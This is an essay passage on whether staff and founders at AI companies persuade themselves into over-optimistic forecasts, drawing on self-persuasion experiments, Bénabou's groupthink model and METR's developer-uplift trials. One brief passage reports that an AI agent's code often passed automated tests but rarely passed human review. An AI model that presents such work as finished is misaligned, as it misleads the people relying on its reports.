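In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, one of the replies published alongside the article, Pinker (2011) accepted the theory where there is an audience to deceive, but thought psychologists applied it too widely. In his view, self-deception requires an accurate belief as well as the mistaken one, and the part of the mind that holds the accurate belief must control what the deceived part knows. Someone who is simply too optimistic has only the mistaken belief.

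Pinker also doubted that people evolved to be overoptimistic in order to motivate themselves. He imagined a venture with a 35% chance of success that is still worth trying. A person who acts only when she thinks the chance is above 50% would have to fool herself into believing it was, say, 70%. It would be simpler to keep the accurate belief, which she may need for other decisions, and act whenever the chance is above 30%. This suggests that self-persuasion could hurt a founder, because she would use the belief that helps her with investors to decide how many chips to order.

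Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argued nearly the opposite, that self-deception benefits the self-deceiver directly and so may have evolved for its own sake. If so, AI researchers who never meet an investor could be as prone to it as their chief executives.

McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, objected that the theory ignored the moral discomfort of deceiving people and whether self-deceivers are believable. They thought people also make self-deceptive statements as signals to themselves, which would help explain why some of these statements sound like rituals and why self-deceivers' words often don't match their thoughts. An executive who repeats a 2028 forecast at every meeting may be trying to convince herself, and may only partly succeed.

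### Persuading others in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether persuading others changes the persuader's own beliefs without settling how that tendency evolved. In a study published in 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half the participants were told that they could earn €15 later by persuading other participants, who played employers, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a reward for accuracy.

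Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so the average estimate should have been 50%. It was 57.8% among people who knew nothing about the interviews and 62.0% among people who expected to persuade someone. This 4.2-point difference would not have been statistically significant without one unusually pessimistic person in the first group. But when the researchers repeated this part with 400 people, the difference was 6.4 points.

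The researchers then tested whether confidence helped people persuade employers. Before the interviews, they gave people feedback on their scores that was wrong a quarter of the time, which made some people more confident than others by luck. In the interview, each person could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. For every 10 points that lucky feedback added to someone's confidence, employers rated their chances about 3 points higher. Some of this effect remained after the researchers accounted for the number each person stated, so the speaker's manner probably mattered too. Real investors ask more questions, but they may also respond to confidence that a founder owes partly to luck.

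*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) looked at how people build up this confidence. Participants took a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then estimated their scores. The other half first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and later gave higher estimates, although both groups had done about equally well and could earn up to $2 for an accurate guess. In one version, participants could choose 10 of their answers to check. Those about to write the essay chose in a way that tended to bring them good news. A founder could do the same by asking her engineers to rerun the tests on which their model usually does well.

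The effect was small, about two-thirds of a question in the online experiment. People also fool themselves more easily about a test they have just taken, because they want to think they are clever. Forecasts about AI are less personal, so experiments on claims about the outside world are more relevant.

### Debaters who believed their side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran such experiments at four international debating competitions. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. Organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The debaters were practised persuaders and knew that their sides were assigned at random.

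Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For the motion on freedom of movement, one statement was about how many British people saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Their own skill couldn't affect those debates, so this estimate was in effect a bet on the strength of their side's case. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

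After 15 minutes of preparation, opposing debaters' estimates of the facts differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side's estimates favouring its own position. Their estimates of who would win in the other rooms differed by about 6 points. The way they divided money between charities showed no clear effect before the debate and a small one afterwards.

Hearing the other side for an hour did little to reduce these gaps. Debaters could name more of the opposing arguments afterwards, but they still disagreed about the facts by 5 points. At the two online competitions, most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. A founder may therefore learn a sceptical investor's objections without becoming less confident.

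Paying debaters to be accurate didn't remove the bias either. When Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from €5 to €50, the gap in factual beliefs did not shrink. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but that could have been chance. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about which side would win. An executive who has raised money many times might likewise describe the current technology accurately and still be too confident about its future.

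Debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for an estimated 44% of the bias in confidence but only 14% of the bias about facts, so collecting one-sided arguments is just part of how people persuade themselves. There was also weak evidence that debaters scored higher when they believed in the side they had to argue.

The gaps in beliefs and confidence, relative to the spread of answers, were about as large as the gap between Mayraz's farmers and bakers. Across all three measures, the average effect was only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. To explain the difference, Schwardmann and colleagues suggested that journals may prefer to publish large effects, and that earlier researchers may have chosen topics on which people were easily swayed. If both sides moved equally far, a debater's beliefs about the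 facts shifted by about 3.5 percentage points, which would take the founder from 30% to 33.5%. But she prepares for months, while the debaters had 15 minutes, and she chose her side. Nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing with more preparation or soon level off.

People who sell things may also persuade themselves. Schwardmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which a commission for recommending an investment made people 17 percentage points more likely to buy it for themselves. They also cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into the poorly performing funds they are paid to sell. They speculate that self-persuasion helps explain Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had raised large sums. Holmes was later convicted of defrauding investors, so if the speculation is right, the company had both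 sincere overconfidence and deliberate deception.

### The odds that founders give themselves

In 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 new American business owners. 81% put their chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third put it at 10 in 10. But only 39% gave other businesses like theirs at least a 7 in 10 chance. Owners who were poorly prepared to run a business were about as optimistic as those who were well prepared.

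These owners were probably too optimistic, since about half of new American businesses close within five years, though not every closure is a failure. The survey is weaker evidence that they persuaded themselves, because people who doubted their chances were less likely to start a business, and many of the owners had probably never pitched to an outside investor.

In a 2010 study, Gavin Cassar followed Americans who were trying to start businesses and found that they overestimated both their chance of getting the business running and its later sales. Those who had prepared financial projections overestimated sales more. Investors usually ask for projections, so preparing a pitch could make founders more optimistic. But Cassar did not randomly assign people to prepare projections, and people with ambitious plans may be more likely to prepare them.

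An organisation that trains start-up founders could test these explanations against each other. It could ask all the founders for private forecasts, randomly choose half to prepare their investor pitches a month before the rest, and then ask everyone again before anyone had met an investor. If the early group had become more optimistic than the other group, preparing the pitch would be the likely cause.

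### Delusion and deception in building projects

The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has long studied forecasts that helped to win money for railways, bridges and other large projects. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, he and two colleagues found that almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. Across the whole sample, costs were on average 28% higher than the estimates, which had not become more accurate in 70 years.

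*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg and two co-authors, 2013) compares two explanations. In delusion, managers make sincere but overoptimistic plans because they neglect how similar projects turned out, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy. In deception, or strategic misrepresentation, promoters knowingly understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved.

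Deception and sincere optimism are hard to tell apart because both produce low estimates of cost. To prove deception, a researcher would have to know what the forecasters intended, and people who lied to win public money have legal and professional reasons not to admit it. In 2002 Flyvbjerg leaned towards deception as the explanation, arguing that honest forecasters would have learned from 70 years of mistakes. But forecasters who sincerely think their project is different may not learn from past mistakes either. Both explanations can apply to one project, for example if engineers produce a range of hopeful estimates and a promoter publishes the lowest.

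Self-persuasion makes deception even harder to distinguish from delusion, because the first can turn into the second. A promoter might choose a low figure for tactical reasons, defend it at public meetings for two years, and come to believe it. An investigator who interviewed her then would find her sincere.

Delusion and deception have different remedies, which offers an indirect way to tell them apart. Comparing a project with similar past ones should help against delusion, while *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* recommends transparency, accountability and better incentives against deception. If forecasters saw the record of similar projects and corrected their estimates without any change in their incentives, their earlier mistakes were probably sincere.

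AI companies now depend on large building projects themselves. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $100 billion in American data centres immediately and up to $500 billion over the following years. Six months later, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, the new company had not completed any data-centre deals and was aiming to build one small centre by the end of the year. The partners announced five more sites that September, so the plan was continuing, though behind schedule. They may have sincerely underestimated how long negotiations would take, or chosen an impressive number for a White House press conference.

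### What AI companies told investors

In May 2019, Sam Altman told an audience in San Francisco that OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. He also said he had no idea how the company might one day make money. OpenAI found ordinary ways to make money first, charging for access to its models from 2020 and selling ChatGPT subscriptions from 2023. Someone only trying to impress investors would probably have invented a business plan, which suggests that Altman meant what he said. But admitting ignorance can also appeal to investors looking for a bold bet.

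In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a more detailed pitch, having obtained documents Anthropic had used to raise money. The company wrote that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the time.

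Anthropic's fundraising plan proved too modest, since Amazon alone had committed $8 billion by November 2024. The plan for the model is harder to judge, because there is no agreed way to measure "ten times as capable". When the 18 months ended in autumn 2024, Anthropic's leading public model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei later wrote that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The $1 billion may have included research, staff and unreleased models, but Anthropic evidently hadn't put a billion-dollar model on sale by then.

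It is too early to judge the claim that nobody could catch up, because it concerns what happens after 2026. But if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's 2026 business plan depended on closing the loop of AI self-improvement, the company does not seem to have treated its position as safe. That is consistent with the 2023 pitch, because its rivals had also trained some of the best models of 2025 and 2026, but it suggests that Anthropic was by then relying on self-improvement for the lasting advantage it had once expected from training the best models.

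The 2023 claim helped raise money by giving investors a reason to act before it was too late. But several of Anthropic's founders had worked on a paper, published in January 2020, a year before they started the company, which showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Someone who believed that could honestly conclude that the best-funded companies would pull ahead. The paper did not show that others could never catch up, so self-persuasion or exaggeration could more easily have shaped that part of the pitch.

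Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells other people at the time can also help show whether it believes its pitch. In March 2023, a month before TechCrunch's report, Anthropic published a statement of its views on AI safety. It said that AI's effects might rival those of the industrial revolution and could begin to arrive within about a decade, but that it wasn't confident things would go well. In the pitch to investors, it said that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. Both documents express the belief that AI would matter enormously, which is some evidence that the company had not made it up for investors.

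Anthropic gave self-improvement less prominence in September 2025, when it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The announcement was mostly about its customers and fast-growing revenue. Private investors may have heard more about self-improvement than the public did. By November 2026 the company was telling stock market investors that its research had met the acceleration threshold, and METR's estimate broadly supported that claim.

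Altman has made looser forecasts. In a 2025 interview quoted by Naked Capitalism, he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, we didn't have extraordinarily capable models that could do things people can't. This is so vague that he could reasonably say it has already come true. A speaker risks little by believing such a forecast, because almost nothing could prove it wrong.

A pitch is a dated record of what a company thought would persuade investors, so nobody can revise the forecast later. But it can't show whether the people who wrote it believed the forecast. Their spending is better evidence, but much of the money belongs to investors, so an executive could order chips for a future she thinks fairly unlikely. Private forecasts from before and after a funding round would be more useful than either. Companies rarely publish them, although a lawsuit can force them to hand over internal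 messages.

### Investors who look for believers

Investors' choices can also make it look as though fundraising has made founders more confident. Suppose 200 founders want money for AI companies, and half are sure that AI will soon improve itself while half are doubtful. If investors fund 30 of the confident founders and 10 of the doubtful ones, three-quarters of the funded founders will be confident, even if none of them changed their mind. The Munich experiment suggests that investors may favor confident founders unintentionally, because confident people are more persuasive.

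Investors, too, may have believed before they heard the pitch. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, told shareholders in June 2024 that he thought he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. Alok Sama, a former SoftBank executive, recalled Son talking obsessively about AI surpassing human intelligence ten years before ChatGPT. Sama said this after the AI boom had begun, so hindsight may have led him to overstate it. In 2025 SoftBank put about $30 billion into OpenAI and brought in another $11 billion from co-investors, after selling its entire $5.8 billion stake in the chipmaker Nvidia.

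If Sama is right, Son already believed superintelligence was coming, and Altman only had to persuade him that OpenAI was the company to build it. An investor who already agrees with a founder's forecast has little reason to ask what would prove it wrong. The founder may leave the meeting with billions of dollars and more confidence, without having learned anything new about AI.

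## How belonging to a mission can shape belief

A researcher who has never pitched to an investor and has promised all her shares to charity may still have a strong motive to believe that AI will soon improve itself. Suppose she thinks advanced AI could kill a great many people, but has taken a job building it. She justifies this by saying that someone will build it within a few years anyway, and that it had better be people who take the danger seriously. If she came to think such AI was 40 years away, her justification would be much weaker, because governments would have time to agree on rules and her own work might be bringing the danger closer. She can avoid that painful thought by continuing to expect AI soon.

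### The argument from urgency

Elon Musk made a blunter version of her argument in June 2025, when he already had an AI company. He had once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He said he had dragged his feet on AI until recently, when he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather take part than watch. Anthropic makes a more careful case in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety leading the field than to leave that position to others.

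Musk's remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book against building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument and suspect that people often find it after deciding to build AI. They write that engineers now say China would otherwise get there first, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began". They add that anyone who expected both outcomes to be horrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. They admit that they are guessing at other people's motives. Their point about treaties is also weaker now, because Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a global slowdown in 2026, and Dario Amodei made the case again in a September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

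A researcher may have chosen her career because of her forecast of AI self-improvement, so accepting the argument from urgency doesn't make her biased. Her reasoning is motivated only if her career now keeps her from revising that forecast.

This motive also doesn't favour the earliest possible date. If AI were going to build its own successors next month, a new recruit could do little about it. Her career makes most sense if the danger is a few years away, near enough that nobody can stop it but far enough that her work could matter. Someone who wanted only a higher share price would have no such reason to prefer a delay. So if the mission biases forecasts, the predicted date should tend to stay a few years away however much time passes. But forecasters with no mission would show the same pattern if they kept finding the remaining problems harder than expected.

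People may also want to believe another step in the argument, that their own company is the careful one. In an online discussion of AI companies, one participant worried that staff at many companies each thought theirs would use its power better than the rival that would replace it. They can't all be right, and some may have come to believe it because they work there, although people also tend to join the company they already trust most.

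### When a prophecy failed

The more the researcher has given up for the mission, the harder it may be for her to admit a mistake. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. The psychologist Leon Festinger developed the theory in the 1950s and illustrated it with a case in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), written with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

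Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had told her followers that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them. The psychologists joined the group, posing as believers, and brought paid observers. They reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, the group became more convinced and began to seek recruits, which it had previously avoided.

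Kelly (2025) read newly unsealed research notes in Festinger's papers and concluded, in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, that much of this was false. Martin and her closest followers had been recruiting for months before the date. Afterwards she recanted, and the group soon broke up. Riecken also helped to produce the behaviour that the book describes. Martin treated him as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to come, he told Charles Laughead, a follower, that he was losing his faith and begged for help. Laughead, who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, replied at length, saying "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back into the house and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message only after that, claiming that the group's goodness had prevented the flood.

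Laughead's remark describes how sacrifice could affect belief, but he made it to someone who was pleading for reassurance. Kelly also cites later studies of religious groups that wrongly predicted the end of the world. In most of these studies, the failed prediction left the group with less conviction, fewer members or less interest in recruiting.

Defenders of dissonance theory, such as the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones, reply that it never depended on this one group, and that Festinger had predicted stronger belief only under certain conditions. The laboratory evidence is mixed. In 2024, researchers at 39 laboratories published a joint replication of a classic experiment in which students write an essay supporting something they disagree with. The students' attitudes moved towards what they had written, but those who felt free to refuse moved no further than the others. Dissonance theory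 predicts that they would, because choosing freely should make the conflict more uncomfortable. The result fits self-persuasion at least as well as dissonance.

If AI research is still not automated at the end of 2028, people at AI companies might lose confidence in their forecasts, as Martin's followers did. But her followers could see on a particular morning that there was no flood. A researcher who gave automation by 2028 a 60% chance won't see her forecast refuted so clearly, and can easily move her date back by two years.

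### Loyalty without money

Psychologists use the term organisational identification for a person's sense of being one with an organisation. In a standard questionnaire by Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth, people report whether they say "we" rather than "they" when talking about the organisation, and whether criticism of it feels like a personal insult. People can score highly without owning any shares in the organisation.

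In a 2007 survey of 252 practising auditors by Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer, auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment. Those who identified strongly with their own profession were less likely to. Because this was a survey, the auditors who identified with a client may have had other reasons to agree with it. But the result raises the possibility that an AI researcher who thinks of herself mainly as a scientist will resist her company's assumptions better than one who thinks of herself mainly as an employee.

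Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor asked American football fans to predict results every week of the 2008 season, and rewarded them for accuracy. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, and just as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. They had no stake in the teams beyond caring about them, and they found out within days whether each prediction was right. An AI researcher may care at least as much about her company's mission, and has to wait much longer to find out whether her forecasts are right. But she has far more expertise than a typical fan, and people may not mind being foolishly hopeful about a game.

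### Bénabou's model of shared denial

Unlike a sports fan, whose optimism doesn't make a defeat any worse for other fans, an employee who ignores bad news can harm colleagues. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) showed how this harm can make denial spread.

In his model, several people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about whether it is worth continuing. If the news is bad, each of them can accept it and stop, which avoids wasted effort but means living with a gloomy outlook until the results arrive. Anyone who instead ignores it and carries on can keep hoping, but makes a worse decision.

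An employee's outcome depends partly on what her colleagues do. If a project is harmful and they ignore the bad news and carry on, they make the outcome worse for her. The news is then more painful to face, so she is more tempted to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". But if her colleagues' extra work would still do her some good, the news is less painful and she is more likely to accept it. For example, engineers who overestimate demand for a safety tool might build a better one than the market justified, which everyone could still use.

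Suppose each member of a project gains 1 if the project is sound and loses 3 if it is flawed, provided everyone carries on. The project initially has an 80% chance of being sound. Half of each member's result depends on her own decision to carry on and half on her colleagues' decisions. The effort of carrying on lowers her payoff by 0.05, and hope or dread affects her 1.2 times as much as the result itself. Then everyone learns that the project is flawed. The table gives one member's total payoff.

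| | Her colleagues accept the news | Her colleagues ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the news | 0 | −3.30 |
| She ignores it | −0.35 | −2.81 |

If her colleagues accept the news, she is better off accepting it too. Carrying on alone would lose her 1.5, plus 0.05 in effort, which is more than the 1.2 she would get from the pleasure of hoping for a gain of 1.

If her colleagues ignore the news, she will lose 1.5 because of them whatever she does. If she accepts the news, dreading that loss lowers her total by another 1.8, to −3.30. If she ignores it too and carries on, her loss doubles to 3, but she avoids the dread. Her hope is weaker than before, because in this model people who habitually ignore bad news know that about themselves. She therefore relies on the original odds and expects an average gain of 0.2, and looking forward to it is worth 0.24 to her. Her total is −2.81, which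 is still better than −3.30, so she ignores the news too.

The same people could therefore all face the facts or all ignore them, and ignoring them would leave everyone much worse off. Both outcomes are possible because the people depend so closely on each other. If only a fifth of each person's result depended on her colleagues, she would lose 1.32 by accepting the news while they ignored it, and she would face the facts whatever they did.

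It is less obvious which bad news people at an AI company would want to ignore. It could be that AI research won't be automated for decades. A company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power would then be in trouble, and every colleague who ordered more would make the trouble worse. Staff who ignored this news would forecast automation too early. The bad news could also be that models are becoming dangerous faster than anyone can make them safe. Colleagues who pressed on would add to the danger, and staff might comfort themselves by thinking they had plenty of time. The model doesn't show which fear is stronger, so it can explain forecasts that are too late as well as forecasts that are too early.

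Bénabou also found that staff tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial, because a manager who ignores bad news can do a worker more harm, including the loss of her job, than a worker who ignores it can do the manager. Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he spends a third, maybe 40%, of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good, according to Fortune. If Bénabou is right, Anthropic's staff will tend to respond to bad news as Amodei does.

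In Bénabou's model, denial is most likely where people's fortunes depend heavily on their colleagues' judgement and they have few ways out. Skilled AI engineers can find other jobs easily, which should make them more realistic, although shares they can't yet sell tie them to their company's fate. Being free to leave doesn't always help. Bénabou notes that employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never sold, although they could have done so at nearly any point.

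He acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, and relied on inquiries into disasters such as Enron's for illustration. Those cases can't show how common the problem is, because nobody investigates a company whose staff ignored warning signs and turned out to be right.

### Pledged shares as a shared stake

Bénabou points out that altruism or a shared identity makes people depend on each other in his sense, even if they exchange no money, because each person then cares what happens to the others. Shares promised to charity may do this too, since many employees want the same causes to benefit.

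One Anthropic employee made a version of this point in an online discussion while defending his decision to keep his shares. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity. He argued that his shares barely changed his incentives, because colleagues had pledged vastly more to causes like those he would choose. He estimated that without any shares he would still have 99% as much altruistic reason to want the company to succeed.

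Pledges, matching shares and the company's charitable fund total about $156 billion, so a 1% rise in the share price would bring charities another $1.56 billion. An employee with $10 million in shares who had pledged half of them would gain $50,000 for herself from the same rise. Even if she valued a dollar for charity at a thousandth of a dollar of her own, the charities' gain would matter to her about 31 times as much as her own gain.

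His argument may be a good reason to think his own shares add little bias, but it implies that the total bias could be much larger. In Mayraz's formula, a forecaster's bias depends on everything she cares about, including what happens to other people. Colleagues who all want the same charities to receive billions of dollars will also lean the same way. People who run charities that expect Anthropic's money could share the bias, even if they have never worked there.

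The calculation probably overstates the effect, though. People don't usually feel a thousand times more strongly about a billion dollars than about a million, and the students in the wheat experiment stood to gain money for themselves, not for charity. The employee also argued that if the value of his shares influenced him much, he would put far more effort into reducing his taxes. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions, and the employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably doubt him.

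He thought his social and professional surroundings distorted his judgement far more than his shares did, and guessed that deciding to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily matter ten times as much. If he is right, a colleague who gave away all her shares but kept the same job and friends would remain almost as biased.

### Members who disagree

In another online discussion, an OpenAI employee described colleagues whose beliefs vary more than we would expect if belonging to a mission strongly shaped belief. He wrote that leaders find it hard to make staff believe specific things, and that for most people a job is just a job. He said the company had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and that new staff brought the cultures of Google and Amazon. He also said that many people who worry about AI causing extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot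 often become stressed and leave.

His account is one person's impression, but it counts against the idea that leaders' expectations spread to everyone below them. It also fits Bénabou's model in one respect, because people who treat their work as just a job have less to gain or lose from what their colleagues do. Employees' attitudes may be different at Anthropic, where, according to Nolan, most early employees came from the AI safety community.

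Staff and leaders also disagreed at NASA. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while its managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. Both groups presumably wanted the shuttle to succeed, so the mission alone doesn't explain the managers' confidence. But the managers decided when to launch. A company can likewise act on its leaders' forecast when most of its staff don't share it.

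Some people at Anthropic have publicly disagreed with the company without leaving. When Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Loyalty evidently did not stop Hubinger from acknowledging bad news about safety.

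These critics disagree with the company more about how dangerous AI progress is than about how fast it is. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman and that "progress is not slowing". On the day of Anthropic's listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, which suggests that they expect it soon.

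Coxon still expects fast progress after leaving Anthropic, which is some evidence that loyalty to the company wasn't the reason he expected it. But he may still be committed to the mission, and campaigners against dangerous AI have their own motives for believing it is close. Following people who left both the company and the safety movement would be more informative. Another test would be to see how colleagues treat an employee who announces that self-improvement is decades away.

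Anthropic's leaders have also acted against the argument from urgency, which holds that less careful rivals will build dangerous AI anyway, so a careful company that slows down lets them get ahead. People who believe in the company's mission can use this argument as an excuse never to slow down. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff out of the teams that make its models more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)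 quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A company in complete denial about danger would hardly have done this. Amodei may still be too hopeful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out great if everyone did their jobs. But outsiders can learn little from the delay about whether Anthropic's dates are too early. Someone who sincerely expected the next model to be dangerously capable would want better security before training it, whether or not she was right.

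## Whether estimates from inside the companies have run high

If incentives make people at AI companies expect too much, their estimates should turn out too high more often than other people's. Some of those estimates can now be compared with results. Some are of uplift, which is how much more a worker produces with AI tools. Others are of acceleration, which is how much faster models improve than they used to, and others are dated forecasts, which name a time by which something will have happened. A company's estimates can be too high on one measure and too low on another. For example, an engineer who doubles her output may hardly change how soon the next model is ready if everyone is waiting for chips.

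### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025, METR tested AI uplift for 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's paper on the trial, reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The programmers therefore thought their uplift was 1.25 when it was about 0.84.

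The developers had no shares in AI companies to make them hope for a high figure, and METR paid them $150 an hour however long the tasks took. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. Machine-learning experts expected the tasks to take 38% less time with AI and economists expected 39% less, so both groups were further off than the developers. If people at an AI company overestimate their uplift, that alone doesn't show they wanted a high figure, because people with no stake make the same mistake.

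The mistake may arise because AI-written code can look more finished than it is. When METR had an AI agent attempt some of the same tasks alone, its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. A developer who sees working code appear in minutes may not count the time she later spends cleaning it up.

These results describe AI tools that are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR (2026) announced in February that it did not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without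 AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so with AI she needs 75 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.33. If she keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will find no uplift.

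METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

### What Anthropic's staff report

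AI companies mostly measure uplift by asking their staff. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said on average that its Claude models made them about 50% more productive. That November it asked fewer than 20 heavy users of a newer model. The median answer was a twofold uplift, and the mean was more than threefold. In an online discussion started by wunan, one participant suspected these figures were inflated, and another didn't believe them because METR's trial had shown how badly people judge their own uplift.

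In March 2026, 130 employees gave a median estimate of 4, which Anthropic said it thought was too high. A company trying only to impress investors would have had little reason to say so. By October, the average estimate had reached about 12 for the most capable model that staff could use internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that this number comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Colleagues can usually see each other's votes, and an employee may not want to seem like the only one who gets little out of the company's product.

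In its May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in the company's February risk report. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and said the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed and value, which can differ a lot. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken her a week by hand. She has worked about 40 times as fast, but the chart may add little to her research if she would never have bothered to build it without AI. METR suspects that when Anthropic's staff estimate how much AI helps them, they think about how long their current tasks would have taken without it, which gives an answer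 closer to the gain in speed than the gain in value.

| Who answered | When | Typical uplift reported |
|---|---|---|
| 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | August 2025 | 1.5 |
| Fewer than 20 heavy users at Anthropic | November 2025 | 2 |
| 349 technical workers, asked about value | February to April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| The same 349, asked about speed | February to April 2026 | 3 |
| 130 Anthropic employees | March 2026 | 4 |
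| Anthropic employees voting on Slack | October 2026 | 12 |

The fairest comparison in the table is between the estimate of 4 from Anthropic's staff and the 3 that METR's respondents gave for speed at about the same time. The Anthropic estimate is a third higher, but its staff were using a stronger model than most people outside could get, and the company gives them a great deal of computing power to run it on. Those advantages could easily account for the difference, so it is at best weak evidence of wishful thinking.

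METR's respondents may also have overestimated. They recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, around the time when AI was slowing down the developers in the trial, although these were mostly different people doing different work. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. It had doubts about two others, and thought a fifth really did have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. Respondents at start-ups tended to report higher uplift, but start-ups also have newer and simpler code, which suits AI better.

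The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimates of 4 and 12 would correspond to actual uplifts of about 2.7 and 8. Nobody knows whether the factor has stayed the same as the tools have changed so much.

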